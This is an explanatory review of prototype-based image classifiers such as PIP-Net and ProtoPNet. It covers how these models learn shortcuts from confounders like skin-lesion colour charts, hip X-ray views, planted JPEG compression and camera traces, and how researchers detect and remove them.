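### PIP-Net and the "sun or dog" problem

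Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) object in *PIP-Net* that ProtoPNet's training pulls images of one class towards the same prototypes, whether or not the matching parts look alike. Their example uses clipart scenes of two children, who are happy in one class because the scene contains a sun or a dog, and sad in the other because it contains neither. A person would expect separate prototypes for the sun and the dog. But because both have the same effect on the label, a network like ProtoPNet could give them nearly the same latent vector and use one prototype for both, so that its explanation would match a sun to a dog as if they looked alike.

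The clipart example is an argument about what the training allows, not a measured result. In a related test on CUB-200-2011, Nauta and colleagues took the ten image patches that best matched each prototype and measured how often they contained the same body part. The average was 46% for ProtoPNet, 65% for PIP-Net with a ResNet backbone, and 93% for PIP-Net with the newer ConvNeXt-tiny backbone, so much of the improvement depends on the backbone.

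PIP-Net uses the channels of its backbone's output as prototypes, rather than separate prototype vectors. A ConvNeXt-tiny backbone has 768 channels, so it gives 768 prototypes. The backbone produces a grid of latent vectors, each with one number per channel, and a softmax rescales each vector so that its numbers are positive and add up to 1. A channel's value at a grid position is the estimated probability that the patch there shows that prototype. PIP-Net keeps each channel's highest value in the grid as a presence score between 0 and 1.

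The channels get their first meanings in pretraining, which uses no class labels. The program alters each training image in two ways that leave it recognisable to a person, and penalises the network when the two views of a patch end up in different channels. With z′ and z″ for the two latent vectors of a patch, and H and W for the height and width of the grid, the loss is

L_A = −(1/HW) · Σ log(z′ · z″)

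Suppose there are only three channels. If the two views of a patch give (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), their dot product is 0.73 and the loss for that patch is 0.31. If the second view gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) instead, the loss is 2.00. The loss is zero only when both views give a value of 1 to the same channel.

The network could minimise the first loss trivially by assigning every patch of every image to one channel. A second loss prevents this by penalising channels that are absent from a whole batch of images. A channel that is clearly present even once in the batch avoids most of the penalty, so the network can keep prototypes for rare features.

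Training then continues with the class labels. The final layer adds up weighted scores as in ProtoPNet, but no weight can be negative and training pushes most weights to zero. On the bird photographs, PIP-Net classified 84.3% correctly with 495 prototypes, of which about four counted towards the predicted species in a typical image. If PIP-Net finds no relevant prototype, all class scores stay near zero and it abstains.

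Agreement between views should help separate the sun from the dog, but it doesn't make a prototype relevant. A colour chart looks much the same in both views and would make an unusually clean prototype. The network also must fill hundreds of channels before it sees any labels, so it will probably use some for marks that recur in the images. A cue that people cannot see would also satisfy the loss if it survives both alterations.

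### Switching off the colour charts

*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* tested the network on two public datasets and two from a Dutch hospital group, Ziekenhuisgroep Twente. The network had to detect malignant lesions in skin photographs (ISIC), any abnormality in X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders (MURA), and fractures in the hospital group's hip and ankle X-rays.

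| Dataset | Training images (with / without finding) | Test images (with / without) | Accuracy | Correct, with finding | Correct, without finding | Prototypes in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | 2,192 / 16,998 | 361 / 2,736 | 94.1% | 67.0% | 97.7% | 119 |
| MURA | 14,873 / 21,935 | 1,530 / 1,667 | 82.1% | 72.0% | 91.3% | 75 |
| Hip | 3,468 / 4,080 | 859 / 1,005 | 94.0% | 94.9% | 93.2% | 99 |
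| Ankle | 12,233 / 8,602 | 3,033 / 2,169 | 77.3% | 76.9% | 77.8% | 29 |

The F1 scores, in the same order, were 72.6%, 84.2%, 94.4% and 74.0%. Between 92.3% and 98.1% of the final weights were zero, and the average number of relevant prototypes per image ranged from 2.5 (ankle) to 13.8 (skin).

The researchers chose ISIC because it has a known confounder. Coloured patches, which are colour calibration charts, appear in half of the photographs of benign lesions and in no others. Earlier work had outlined the charts, so the researchers could identify the suspect prototypes by calculation. They counted a prototype as chart-related if at least 20% of its matches overlapped a chart, and found 43 such prototypes.

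They then pasted charts into the malignant test photographs. This paired the cue with the wrong class, which the experiments with coloured squares on birds did not do. Finally, they set the weights of all chart-related prototypes to zero, without retraining, and repeated the test.

| Test images | Correct, original network | Correct, chart prototypes off |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| All without a chart | 89.9% | 88.9% |
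| All benign | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| Benign, with a chart | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without a chart | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a chart pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

The original network recognised about 242 of the 361 malignant lesions, but only 33 when a chart was next to them. In one photograph with a chart, the benign class scored 271.7 points and the malignant class 48.1. With the chart prototypes off, the benign score fell to 0.2 and the malignant score stayed at 48.1. Test accuracy did not reveal the problem. It fell slightly after the repair, so anyone using it to choose between the two networks would have picked the original, despite its dangerous flaw.

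The repair was good but not perfect. Pasting a chart into photographs of malignant lesions still reduced the share recognised from 69.3% to 65.7%, a loss of about 13 lesions. The chart may have covered something useful, or some of the remaining prototypes may still have responded to it. The repaired network also did better on benign photographs with a chart (99.9%) than on those without (93.8%). The lesions photographed with charts may have been easier to classify, or the network may still have relied slightly on the chart.

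The 20% threshold also reduced accuracy on benign photographs without a chart by 1.8 points, so some of the disabled prototypes must have been responding to skin or lesions too. In benign photographs with a chart, the average number of relevant prototypes dropped from 13.6 to 2.6. The published number of prototypes in use is 119 in one place and 113 in another, and neither is consistent with the 75 reported to remain after 43 were removed.

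### Text, casts and the emergency room

No one had outlined the artefacts in the X-rays, so the researchers found them by looking at each prototype's best-matching patches and the whole images those patches came from. Pretraining on the hip X-rays produced prototypes for markers, tags and background, including one for text in the upper-right corner of a few images. These prototypes had no influence on the diagnosis, but they could help someone check whether a dataset still contains patients' names. In MURA, however, a prototype for rotated text counted towards "normal".

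Most of the strongest MURA prototypes for "abnormal" showed metal plates, screws and shoulder prostheses. These prototypes are correct under the dataset's definition, which counts any image with such hardware as abnormal. One of them also revealed an image with metal that had been mislabeled as normal. However, hardware prototypes would be of little use to a hospital trying to find untreated disease.

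One "fracture" prototype for ankle X-rays matched casts and splints. The X-rays showing them came from follow-up visits and should not have been in the dataset. The researchers recommend using the prototype to find and remove such images before a model learns to use casts as a shortcut.

The most serious case was in the hip data, where 20 of the 42 prototypes that counted towards a fracture responded only to one view of the hip. Staff take this view in the emergency room, for patients who cannot move, and never in the outpatient clinic. A patient who cannot move is much more likely to have a broken hip, so the view alone predicts the label well. When the researchers switched these prototypes off, roughly half of the images with this view scored zero for both classes. In one image, the fracture score fell from 121.0 to 0.

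For those images, the network's only evidence of a fracture was the view. Abstaining is safer than making a diagnosis based on how the patient was lying, but it leaves the network useless for many of the patients most likely to need it. The skin photographs contained other evidence the network could use. With the hip X-rays, the network seems to have learned the shortcut instead of whatever else it might have learned about these fractures, and deleting prototypes cannot add that knowledge. The researchers suggest retraining the final layer after the deletions, or letting people reject prototypes earlier in training, while the network can still adapt.

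### Shortcut or discovery

Lay participants did so well in the earlier experiments because most people can tell whether a heat map lies on a bird or on a branch. Medical images are harder to judge, since few people can tell whether a pale line near a hip joint matters. Even someone who recognises the joint has to know how the hospital takes its X-rays to see that the view is a confounder.

Some prototypes matched what doctors already know, although the network had learned from images labelled only "fracture" or "no fracture". With help from a trauma surgeon, the researchers compared the ankle prototypes with the Weber classification, which sorts fractures of the fibula into three types. The most frequent prototype consistently located these fractures, and responded more strongly to type B, the most common type, than to type C. Another matched the lower end of the inner ankle bone, where fractures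 are also common.

The strongest hip prototype is harder to judge. It matched where the head of the thigh bone meets its socket, although the fracture was often slightly lower. The researchers suggest that white lines in these patches may be signs of arthritis and bone degeneration, which are associated with age and bone loss, and therefore with fractures. This is medically plausible, but if so, the network is partly estimating the patient's risk of breaking a hip, when the doctor wants to know whether the hip is already broken. A few weaker ankle prototypes matched soft tissue with no apparent medical relevance.

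*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* leaves open whether the hip prototypes are shortcuts, and also expresses the hope that prototypes might reveal features that medicine doesn't know about yet. The same picture could support either view. Rejecting every unfamiliar prototype would rule out discoveries, but an expert who accepts each one that has a plausible explanation will let confounders through. Looking longer at the patches won't settle the question, as with the skin-cancer prototype that Proto-RSet could not remove.

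Radiologists also disagree with each other about how to classify the edges of breast masses. In earlier studies, their agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Marking the relevant region in advance

Experts can instead mark the relevant regions before training, as in the method that Bontempelli and colleagues compared with ProtoPDebug. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues developed this method for mammograms in *IAIA-BL* (2021), after an ordinary ProtoPNet scored well on the validation images but some of its prototypes for spiculated (spiky-edged) masses showed healthy tissue.

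The network classifies the edges of a mass as spiculated, indistinct or clearly defined, then predicts malignancy from the three class scores alone. A radiologist's markings become a mask that is 0 on the relevant pixels and 1 elsewhere. For each marked image, the program multiplies the heat map of every prototype of the correct class by the mask, which leaves only the activation outside the marked region, and adds the size of that activation to the training loss. Training also penalizes prototypes of the other two classes for matching anywhere in the image.

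Barnett and colleagues measured the effect as activation precision, the share of the most strongly activated 5% of pixels that lies inside the relevant region. For the whole lesion, it rose from 0.51 with ProtoPNet to 0.94. For the marked part of the edge, it rose from 0.24 to 0.41, so more than half of these pixels still lay outside the part the radiologist considered decisive. A high score was to be expected, since the loss penalises almost exactly what the measure counts. Both also depend on the heat map pointing to the right place.

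The markings did not reduce accuracy on the main task. For the type of edge, the network's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.951, compared with 0.911 for ProtoPNet and 0.947 for an ordinary network. For malignancy, it was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network and 0.91 for radiologists, but this comparison used only 75 test cases and the confidence intervals overlap.

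The method required experts to mark the training images. Barnett and colleagues call detailed markings expensive and designed the method to need few of them. A radiologist marked the edges in 30 images. A later paper on the same model counts 15 marked lesions in the training set, five of each kind. The remaining training images each needed a rectangle around the mass, drawn by a breast-imaging specialist, and the program penalised activation outside those rectangles too.

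The penalty has an advantage over a list of forbidden patches because nobody has to identify the confounder in advance. But it cannot act on a confounder inside the marked region, and it may not be enough for one outside, as in Bontempelli and colleagues' test with coloured squares.

*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested the mammography model on images from outside Duke University, where it was developed. One set came from Emory University and the other from iCAD, which sells software for reading mammograms. The AUC for classifying the type of edge fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 on the Emory images and 0.70 on the iCAD images, whose labels only separate spiculated masses from all others. Activation precision for the lesion stayed high, at 1.00 for Emory and 0.92 for iCAD.

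ProtoPNet's activation precision was much lower on the same images, at 0.77 and 0.55, yet its AUC was about the same, at 0.65 and 0.70. The ordinary network's AUC was 0.68 and 0.72. The network trained to ignore healthy tissue around the lesion did no better on images from new hospitals, which suggests that this tissue was not the main source of the networks' errors.

Moffett and colleagues attribute the decline to differences between the patient groups and images, and to the small datasets available. Equipment may also have contributed, since all of the Emory images came from Hologic machines, while 15 of the 78 Duke test images did and the rest came from GE machines. But GE was also the most common make in the iCAD set, where performance fell too. Radiologists at different sites may also label edges differently. Whatever the cause, a prototype can match the right part of the image and still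 depend on something there that doesn't carry over to another hospital.

### What newer medical models have tested

Oghbaie, Araújo and Bogunović (2025) present *PiPViT*, a model for retinal images. They write that PIP-Net remains prone to shortcuts and that their own design can "mitigate the risk of shortcut learning". They keep PIP-Net's channels and agreement loss but use a transformer backbone, which they pretrain on images at several resolutions. They argue that this should weaken accidental links between a lesion's appearance and its location.

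Their evaluation covers accuracy, inspection of the prototypes, and comparison with known signs of disease, including 1,132 boxes that mark drusen (deposits under the retina) in 105 scans. A match with drusen is good evidence that a prototype is relevant, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts in other prototypes. In one of the datasets, the training and test scans come from different clinical studies, which gives some protection against cues specific to one study. This split is a weaker test for shortcuts than the one on ISIC, where the researchers inserted a known artefact and counted how many diagnoses changed. Barnett and colleagues proposed trying their markings on data with known confounders as a possible next step, so the direct evidence for the mammography model also concerns where prototypes match and how well predictions transfer.

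PIP-Net may not transfer easily to other medical tasks. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which introduces a competing model, describes training PIP-Net on chest X-rays with 14 possible labels and testing it on 668 images. PIP-Net produced usable predictions for only two labels, "No Finding" (AUC 0.84) and "Support Devices" (AUC 0.61), the second of which refers to equipment. It scored exactly zero on every measure for the other 12. Random guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5, so the zeros look like a failure in training or evaluation rather than poor diagnostic ability. One possible reason is that PIP-Net's training makes the classes compete for each image, whereas a chest X-ray can show several findings at once.

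Clinicians have also had little chance to switch prototypes off themselves. Geerdink, Zhao and colleagues (2025), members of the hospital group that supplied the hip and ankle X-rays, wrote in *Developing Interactive Systems for Enhanced Communication and Feedback Between Medical Experts and Explainable AI Models* that nobody had yet built an interface to connect models like PIP-Net with everyday clinical work.

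## Compression traces behind sensible-looking bird prototypes

Hoffmann and colleagues planted a cue that is much harder to notice than a coloured square, a calibration chart or a plaster cast, which a person can name by looking at the right patch. They compressed the photographs of half the bird species in CUB-200-2011, trained a ProtoPNet on the mixture, and compared its similarity scores for compressed and clean copies of the same test photograph. The two copies look nearly the same to a person, so a large difference in scores would mean that the network is using something besides the visible bird.

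### The condition under test

Hoffmann and colleagues start from an existing definition of interpretability: a system must describe its decisions simply, in terms that mean something to the user. They add that the description must match the system's actual reasoning. ProtoPNet's descriptions are pairs of patches. People explain decisions to each other in a similar way ("this head looks like that one"), which works because both see the resemblance for the same reasons. If the network matches patches for other reasons, a user would have to make sense of the latent vectors themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if this holds:

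two patches look similar to the network ⇔ two patches look similar to a person

The left-to-right half fails when the network gives a high score to patches that look different to people. This may happen even with ordinary photographs. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example in which ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, gives scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to matches that people may not find similar. Hoffmann and colleagues test the left-to-right half in a separate experiment with tiny changes to the pixels. The JPEG experiment tests the right-to-left half, which requires a high score for any two patches that look alike to a person.

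The argument concerns why a network rates two patches as similar, but the condition only checks whether its ratings match people's. A network could agree with people on every pair of patches in an ordinary test set and still rely on a cue that happens to accompany the visible resemblance. Testing it on two copies of a photograph that differ only in that cue can reveal this. The condition also treats similarity as yes or no, whereas the network gives graded scores, so someone has to decide how large a drop in score counts as a failure.

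### Two copies of one photograph

According to *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), JPEG converts an image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, averages the colour channels over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, and then rounds the values. This makes the file smaller, but it removes some fine detail and leaves faint traces. The rounding is coarser at lower quality settings.

The experiment had five steps:

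1. The researchers drew 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed all their photographs at quality 20. They left the other 100 species alone. (The dataset's photographs are already JPEG files, so "clean" means without this extra compression.)
2. They trained a ProtoPNet on the mixture with Chen and colleagues' settings, once for each of three backbones.
3. They took a test photograph of a compressed species, compressed it in the same way and checked that the network classified it correctly.
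4. They noted which prototype had the highest score on this copy.
5. They gave the network the clean copy and read off the same prototype's score.

In the published examples, the prototype and the matching patch of the compressed copy look alike to a person, and the score is high. The score drops sharply on the clean copy, although the patch looks the same.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether compression changes the ranking of prototypes. They took the 75 highest-scoring prototypes for a compressed copy and plotted their scores on both copies, then did the same starting from the clean copy. The order changed in both cases, so a user with the clean file would see different prototypes at the top of the explanation than a user with the compressed file. A drop of the same proportion in every score would have been less worrying, because the same prototypes would have stayed on top.

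### What the cue did to accuracy

The researchers used the original test set, which has no added compression, and an altered version in which they compressed the photographs of the same 100 species as in training. The table also gives the accuracy of ProtoPNets trained only on clean photographs.

| Backbone | Trained without the cue, original test set | Trained with the cue, altered test set | Trained with the cue, original test set |
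|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75% | 80.19% | 44.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58% | 82.14% | 46.12% |
| VGG-19 | 76.39% | 81.08% | 49.60% |

When the test photographs contained the cue, the networks were 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the ones trained without it. When the cue was missing, their accuracy was 31 to 36 points lower. Lost detail cannot explain the lower accuracy, because the clean photographs have more detail than the compressed ones.

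The two test sets differ only in the photographs of the 100 compressed species, so these photographs account for the whole drop in accuracy. Because they make up about half of each test set, accuracy on these species fell by roughly twice the overall drop: 71 points with ResNet-18, 72 with ResNet-34 and 63 with VGG-19. If ResNet-18 was equally accurate on both halves of the altered test set, it recognised only about 9% of the clean photographs of these species.

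All the compressed species shared the cue, so the network could use it to rule out half of the species but still had to learn what the birds look like to choose among the remaining 100. In the experiment with coloured squares, by contrast, each colour belonged to a single species, so the network could identify the species from the colour alone.

The cue helped so little because it could prevent only errors that confuse a compressed species with an uncompressed one. The ResNet-18 network trained without the cue misclassified about 24% of the test photographs. The researchers chose at random which half of the species would have compressed photographs, so around half of those errors should be of this kind. The cue could therefore add at most about 12 points of accuracy, and only if the network's next choice were always right. The actual gain was 4.4 points, and compression may also have reduced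 accuracy somewhat.

The same cue does far more harm on a clean photograph of a compressed species, because it counts against the right answer and in favour of 100 wrong ones. Projection takes every prototype of a compressed species from a compressed photograph, so 1,000 of the 2,000 prototypes can contain the trace. A clean photograph probably matches these less well and the other 1,000 better. As in the two-number example, the cue can then outweigh shape and make a similar-looking species from the uncompressed half win.

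### Why the display gives no hint

The displayed prototype is a patch from a compressed photograph, so it contains compression traces. But it also shows a part of the bird that an expert would look at, so users have no reason to suspect that the score depends on the compression.

The heat map doesn't help either, because compression affects the whole photograph. In the simplest case, removing the traces adds the same amount to the squared distance at every grid position, so the heat map still peaks on the same part of the bird and the rectangle hardly moves. Real traces are stronger in some parts of a picture than in others, so the peak may shift a little. Mainly the score changes, and a user with only one copy of the photograph cannot know what the other would have scored.

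Hoffmann and colleagues call the traces barely perceptible, but they didn't test this on viewers. Quality 20 is strong compression, and someone who compared the copies closely might notice blocky edges. The explanation would still be inadequate, because the viewer would say both copies show the same bird part, and nothing on the screen would connect the edges to the score.

Removing prototypes, which worked reasonably well against squares and colour charts, is not much use here. If all the prototypes of the compressed species contain the trace, removing the cue means removing every prototype of 100 species. ProtoPDebug's forbidden list has a similar problem, because a forbidden cut-out would penalise matches with the bird's head as well as with the traces.

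### Random compression during training

Hoffmann and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by giving every training image a 50% chance of being compressed at quality 20. Accuracy on the altered and original test sets was then 74.70% and 76.32% with ResNet-18, 76.58% and 77.70% with ResNet-34, and 74.59% and 76.30% with VGG-19. The gap between the two test sets shrank to less than two points and changed direction. Accuracy was now slightly higher on the original images, as one would expect if compression only removes some detail.

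Hoffmann and colleagues write that countermeasures make ProtoPNets more robust but less accurate. For random compression, the size of the drop in accuracy depends on the comparison. Accuracy with ResNet-18 fell from 80.19% to 74.70%, but the higher figure included the benefit of the shortcut. Compared with the networks trained without the cue, on the original test set, random compression changed accuracy by +0.6 points for ResNet-18, −1.9 for ResNet-34 and −0.1 for VGG-19, so it reduced accuracy little, if at all.

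The explanations improved less clearly than the accuracy. The researchers plotted the top 75 prototypes again for the same three photographs and found the scores "much less erratic" than before, but differences between the copies remained. The researchers conclude that random compression does not completely solve the problem, though someone who looked only at the accuracy figures would probably think it did.

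Their description does not specify whether the remedy started from the mixture or from clean photographs. The results suggest clean ones, because the network did better on the original test set than on the altered one. If the remedy had started from the mixture, the compressed species would have had no clean training photographs, while random compression would have left about half of the other species' images clean. A clean photograph would then still have been a sure sign of an uncompressed species, and the network should have done worse on the original test set.

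A hospital that receives compressed images from one clinic and clean ones from another cannot restore the lost detail, so adding random compression may leave part of the cue in place. Compressing every image to the same low quality would probably remove more of the cue, but images compressed twice may still differ from those compressed once.

### How much the experiment establishes

The accuracy figures are strong evidence that a ProtoPNet can rely heavily on a cue that its explanations do not reveal. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the best network by its accuracy on the test set, which slightly inflates the accuracies but is very unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

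The evidence on similarity scores is thinner. The main examples are three photographs, one per backbone, and the appendix adds cases in which the researchers say the experiment "was successful". The paper reports no average drop for the whole test set. The procedure also makes a drop more likely, because it selects the prototype with the highest of 2,000 scores on the compressed copy, and that prototype's score will tend to be lower on any other version of the picture. A fairer measure would average the change over all test photographs and compare it with the change in a ProtoPNet trained without the cue, since compression may also affect that network's scores somewhat.

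The accuracy figures partly fill this gap. ProtoPNet's final layer receives only similarity scores, so if two copies of a photograph get different labels, some of the scores must have changed. With the ResNet backbones, at least seven in ten photographs of the compressed species went from a right label to a wrong one, so score changes must have been common. Their size is less certain, because a small change can flip a close decision.

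The researchers also tested only one artefact, at one strength, and linked it perfectly to the species in training. They suspect that other kinds of noise, such as those in MRI and ultrasound images, would have similar effects, but they didn't test any. Links in real datasets will usually be weaker, though Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that traces of cameras and image processing accompany certain image contents in large training sets without anyone planting them. An experiment with a planted cue cannot show how often a prototype network uses such traces.

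### Replies and tests on newer networks

*The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) discusses the experiment under "continuity", the requirement that similar inputs get similar explanations, and reports that ProtoPNet assigns drastically lower scores to the perturbed images. In the JPEG experiment, however, the compressed copies scored high and the untouched ones low. Lower scores for the compressed copies would have shown only that the network was fragile, but the actual result shows that it had learned to associate compression with those species. Training on more varied images may help with either problem, but only the learned association is a reason to check whether images of different classes came from different sources.

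Nauta and Seifert also hold that a part-prototype network's reasoning is correct by design, and that only the pictures of the prototypes may be unfaithful. Like Rudin's similar claim, this is true of the arithmetic. The displayed scores did decide the label in the JPEG experiment, but the explanation did not show the user that a score was high partly because of the file's compression. An explanation can therefore be correct in Nauta and Seifert's sense without meeting the requirement of Hoffmann and colleagues that a description match the network's internal reasoning.

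Nauta and colleagues claim that PIP-Net's training brings prototype similarity closer to human perception, "thereby closing a perceived semantic gap". Nauta and Seifert point out that this training could include compression among its image alterations. This might work better than random compression does in ProtoPNet, because PIP-Net's agreement loss would directly penalise matches that depend on compression traces.

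Training on varied images does not always make prototype matching more stable. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) tested whether networks find the same prototypes after transformations of the test image, such as cropping or rotation. ProtoTree did, but ProtoPNet was less stable, and altering its training images in the same way as ProtoTree's did not make it more stable. The paper suggests that ProtoTree is more stable because it has far fewer prototypes, which may lie further apart in the latent space.

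Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, come closest to repeating the comparison on newer models. They tested ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, on four datasets of birds, cars and other animals. For each test image they made an altered copy and measured how much the scores of the five best-matching prototypes changed. With s for the score on the original and s′ for the score on the copy, the relative change is

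|s − s′| / s

so a drop from 4 to 3 counts as 25%. They also recorded changes in the ranking of the prototypes and in the predicted class.

PIP-Net was the most stable of the three in where its prototypes matched and how strongly, and its predicted class also stayed relatively stable. Its prototypes still changed rank in some cases, which Schlinge and colleagues attribute to nearly equal scores among the top five. ProtoPNet was more sensitive on a dataset of ten kinds of animal than on the harder bird and car datasets. Schlinge and colleagues take this as a sign that it relies on simple image features when the task is easy.

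These results are weak evidence about compression as a shortcut. The altered copies combined mild JPEG compression (quality 90) with noise, blur and changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, so nobody can tell which of them changed a score. All three networks had trained on images with changes of this general kind. Most importantly, the compression in these copies had no link to the labels in training. PIP-Net's stability on them therefore doesn't show how it would behave if half of its classes came from compressed files.

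The stability score in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) covers the whole test set, unlike the comparison of JPEG scores. It is the share of a class's test images in which a prototype stays on the same body part after researchers add noise, averaged over all prototypes, so it measures only location. If removing compression lowers the whole heat map evenly, a prototype can stay on the bird's head in every photograph and have a perfect stability score even though its similarity scores fall sharply. For a proper replication, researchers would have to plant the cue again and measure the change in similarity scores over the whole test set. No one seems to have published one for PIP-Net or any other newer prototype network.

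## Camera and processing traces in pretrained backbones

Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately made compression correlate perfectly with bird species. For a similar cue to arise unplanned, the backbone's features must encode how an image file was made, and the files must differ in this respect between classes. Two studies by largely the same researchers examined both conditions, though neither used prototypes.

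In the earlier paper, *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 pretrained encoders, which here means backbones that output one vector for the whole image instead of a grid of vectors. The supervised encoders learned to classify ImageNet photographs, as the backbones of most part-prototype networks do. The self-supervised encoders learned without labels, from altered views of the same image. The vision-language encoders, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learned to match images with captions.

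### Reading the file settings from frozen features

The first measure is how well a simple classifier can predict how an image file was processed from the encoder's output. Ramos and colleagues recompressed ImageNet photographs with one of six JPEG settings, each pairing a quality of 75, 85 or 95 with one of two ways of storing colour. They trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the frozen encoder's output vector alone. If the vectors held no trace of the setting, the classifier would be right one time in six.

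All six settings are much milder than the quality of 20 in the bird experiment, and people often cannot see the difference. Guesses of the setting from the best vision-language encoders were still correct more than 80% of the time. Many supervised encoders also revealed the setting, mostly those in the ConvNeXt family, which includes PIP-Net's stronger backbone. The self-supervised encoders generally revealed the least.

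A photograph's camera can't be changed afterwards, so the researchers collected 356,459 Flickr photographs whose files record the camera and its settings. A classifier could also guess the camera from the content, for example if people photograph birds with particular lenses. The researchers therefore blanked out the central 95% of each image, which left too little for the encoders to recognise the content, and made sure that no photographer's work appeared in both the training and test sets. From the remaining rim, the classifier identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every vision-language encoder, and more than 30% with some, compared with 11% by chance. Accuracy was higher without the blanking, which suggests that camera and content are correlated in ordinary photographs.

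Detecting a trace with a classifier does not by itself show that the trace affects anything else the network does.

### When shared traces compete with shared content

The second measure, distraction, is how much the traces interfere with recognising what is in the picture. Ramos and colleagues classified each ImageNet test photograph by a vote among the ten training photographs with the most similar vectors. As in a part-prototype network, the label depends on similarity to stored examples.

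They compared accuracy under two arrangements. In one, the test photograph and all training photographs of its class had the same compression setting, and all other classes had a different one. In the other, the test photograph shared its setting with the wrong classes but not with its own. The visible content was the same in both, so any difference in accuracy came from the compression traces. Stojnić and colleagues later used this difference, in percentage points, as a distraction score.

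Compression affected the encoders most, followed by sharpening and resizing. Vision-language encoders were the most affected and self-supervised ones the least. But when all the training photographs had one setting and the test photograph had another, accuracy usually fell only slightly. Ordinary robustness tests use this setup and can miss the problem, because a trace reduces accuracy most when it differs between classes.

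To test for camera traces, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder was given one photograph and had to find the other photograph of the same subject. Every encoder did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One encoder's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to below 85%.

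Ramos and colleagues describe the two compression arrangements as extreme cases. How often similar ones occur depends on how strongly file settings correlate with content in real collections.

### How strong the natural links are

Stojnić and colleagues measured this with Cramér's V. To calculate it, one makes a table with a row for each class and a column for each file setting, and counts the images in each cell. The statistic χ² adds up how far these counts depart from those expected if class and setting were unrelated. With n images, and k for the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller,

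V = √(χ² / (n · (k − 1)))

V is 0 if class and setting are unrelated. If there are more classes than settings, V is 1 when the class completely determines the setting.

For compression settings, V was 0.047 in the usual ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Both values are low, but Stojnić and colleagues rely on the comparison between them rather than on their size. Part of each value is probably chance, because V is rarely 0 in a finite sample. If class labels and compression settings were unrelated, and there were more classes than settings, V would be about √((classes − 1)/n) for n images, or roughly 0.028 for ImageNet-1k and 0.039 for ImageNet-21k. Unless the published values already allow for chance, subtracting the square of this chance value from V² and taking the square root leaves about 0.038 and 0.054, so the link is still stronger in the larger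 dataset.

Across four architectures, encoders trained on ImageNet-21k retained more information about camera and processing traces, and were more affected by them, than encoders trained on ImageNet-1k. This is consistent with the ImageNet-21k encoders having learned the traces as a shortcut. But ImageNet-21k also has many more images and classes, and the training recipes differed slightly, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

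A controlled experiment by Stojnić and colleagues gives better evidence. They assigned each ImageNet-1k class one of 22 compression settings, all with a quality between 75 and 95. They gave each training photograph its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, which makes V roughly equal to p. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for each of several values of p.

As p rose, the compression setting became easier to read from the network's vectors, and distraction increased. Accuracy on the original test photographs stayed about the same when the link was weak and fell when it was strong. Accuracy rose on test photographs with the same planted link, as it had in the bird experiment. Resizing, manufacturer and aperture also became easier to read, although only compression had been linked to the class. The network had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel detail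 in general. The effect seemed stronger when some classes had a fixed setting for all their photographs than when every class had a fixed setting for only some of its photographs.

At p = 0, compression was harder to read than in a network trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as a sign that the natural links have an effect. However, the network at p = 0 had also seen every class under all 22 settings, which by itself teaches a network to ignore compression. Stojnić and colleagues also trained networks on artificial images from Stable Diffusion, all compressed in the same way, so compression could not indicate the class. A classifier still identified the compression setting correctly 29.9% of the time. They suggest that the image generator reproduces traces from its own training photographs. A network that uses fine detail to recognise objects may also register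 compression even when compression predicts nothing.

For cameras, the researchers used about 40 million captioned web images with camera data from a collection called Re-LAION-2B, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Football photographs tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and photographs of birds and of kitchens differed in exposure time. From these images they made three collections of 6.4 million each:

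- A random sample, with the natural link between topic and camera data (V = 0.255).
- A collection with a stronger link (V = 0.396). For each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity, it included only the 40 most common topics.
- A collection with a weaker link (V = 0.166), in which the topics were more evenly spread within each combination.

Networks trained on the collection with the strongest link were the most affected by camera type and the worst at recognising content. Those trained on the collection with the weakest link tended to be the least affected and were the best at recognising content. A classifier's accuracy at reading the camera data followed no clear order across the collections. This evidence is less clean than the compression experiment's, because selecting images also changed which images the networks were trained on. The three values also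 can't be compared directly with those for ImageNet, because the labels differ.

### Hiding the traces

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies on networks with only natural links. The first adds random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale during training, so that fine pixel detail is less reliable for predicting the label. Blurring alone reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to cameras.

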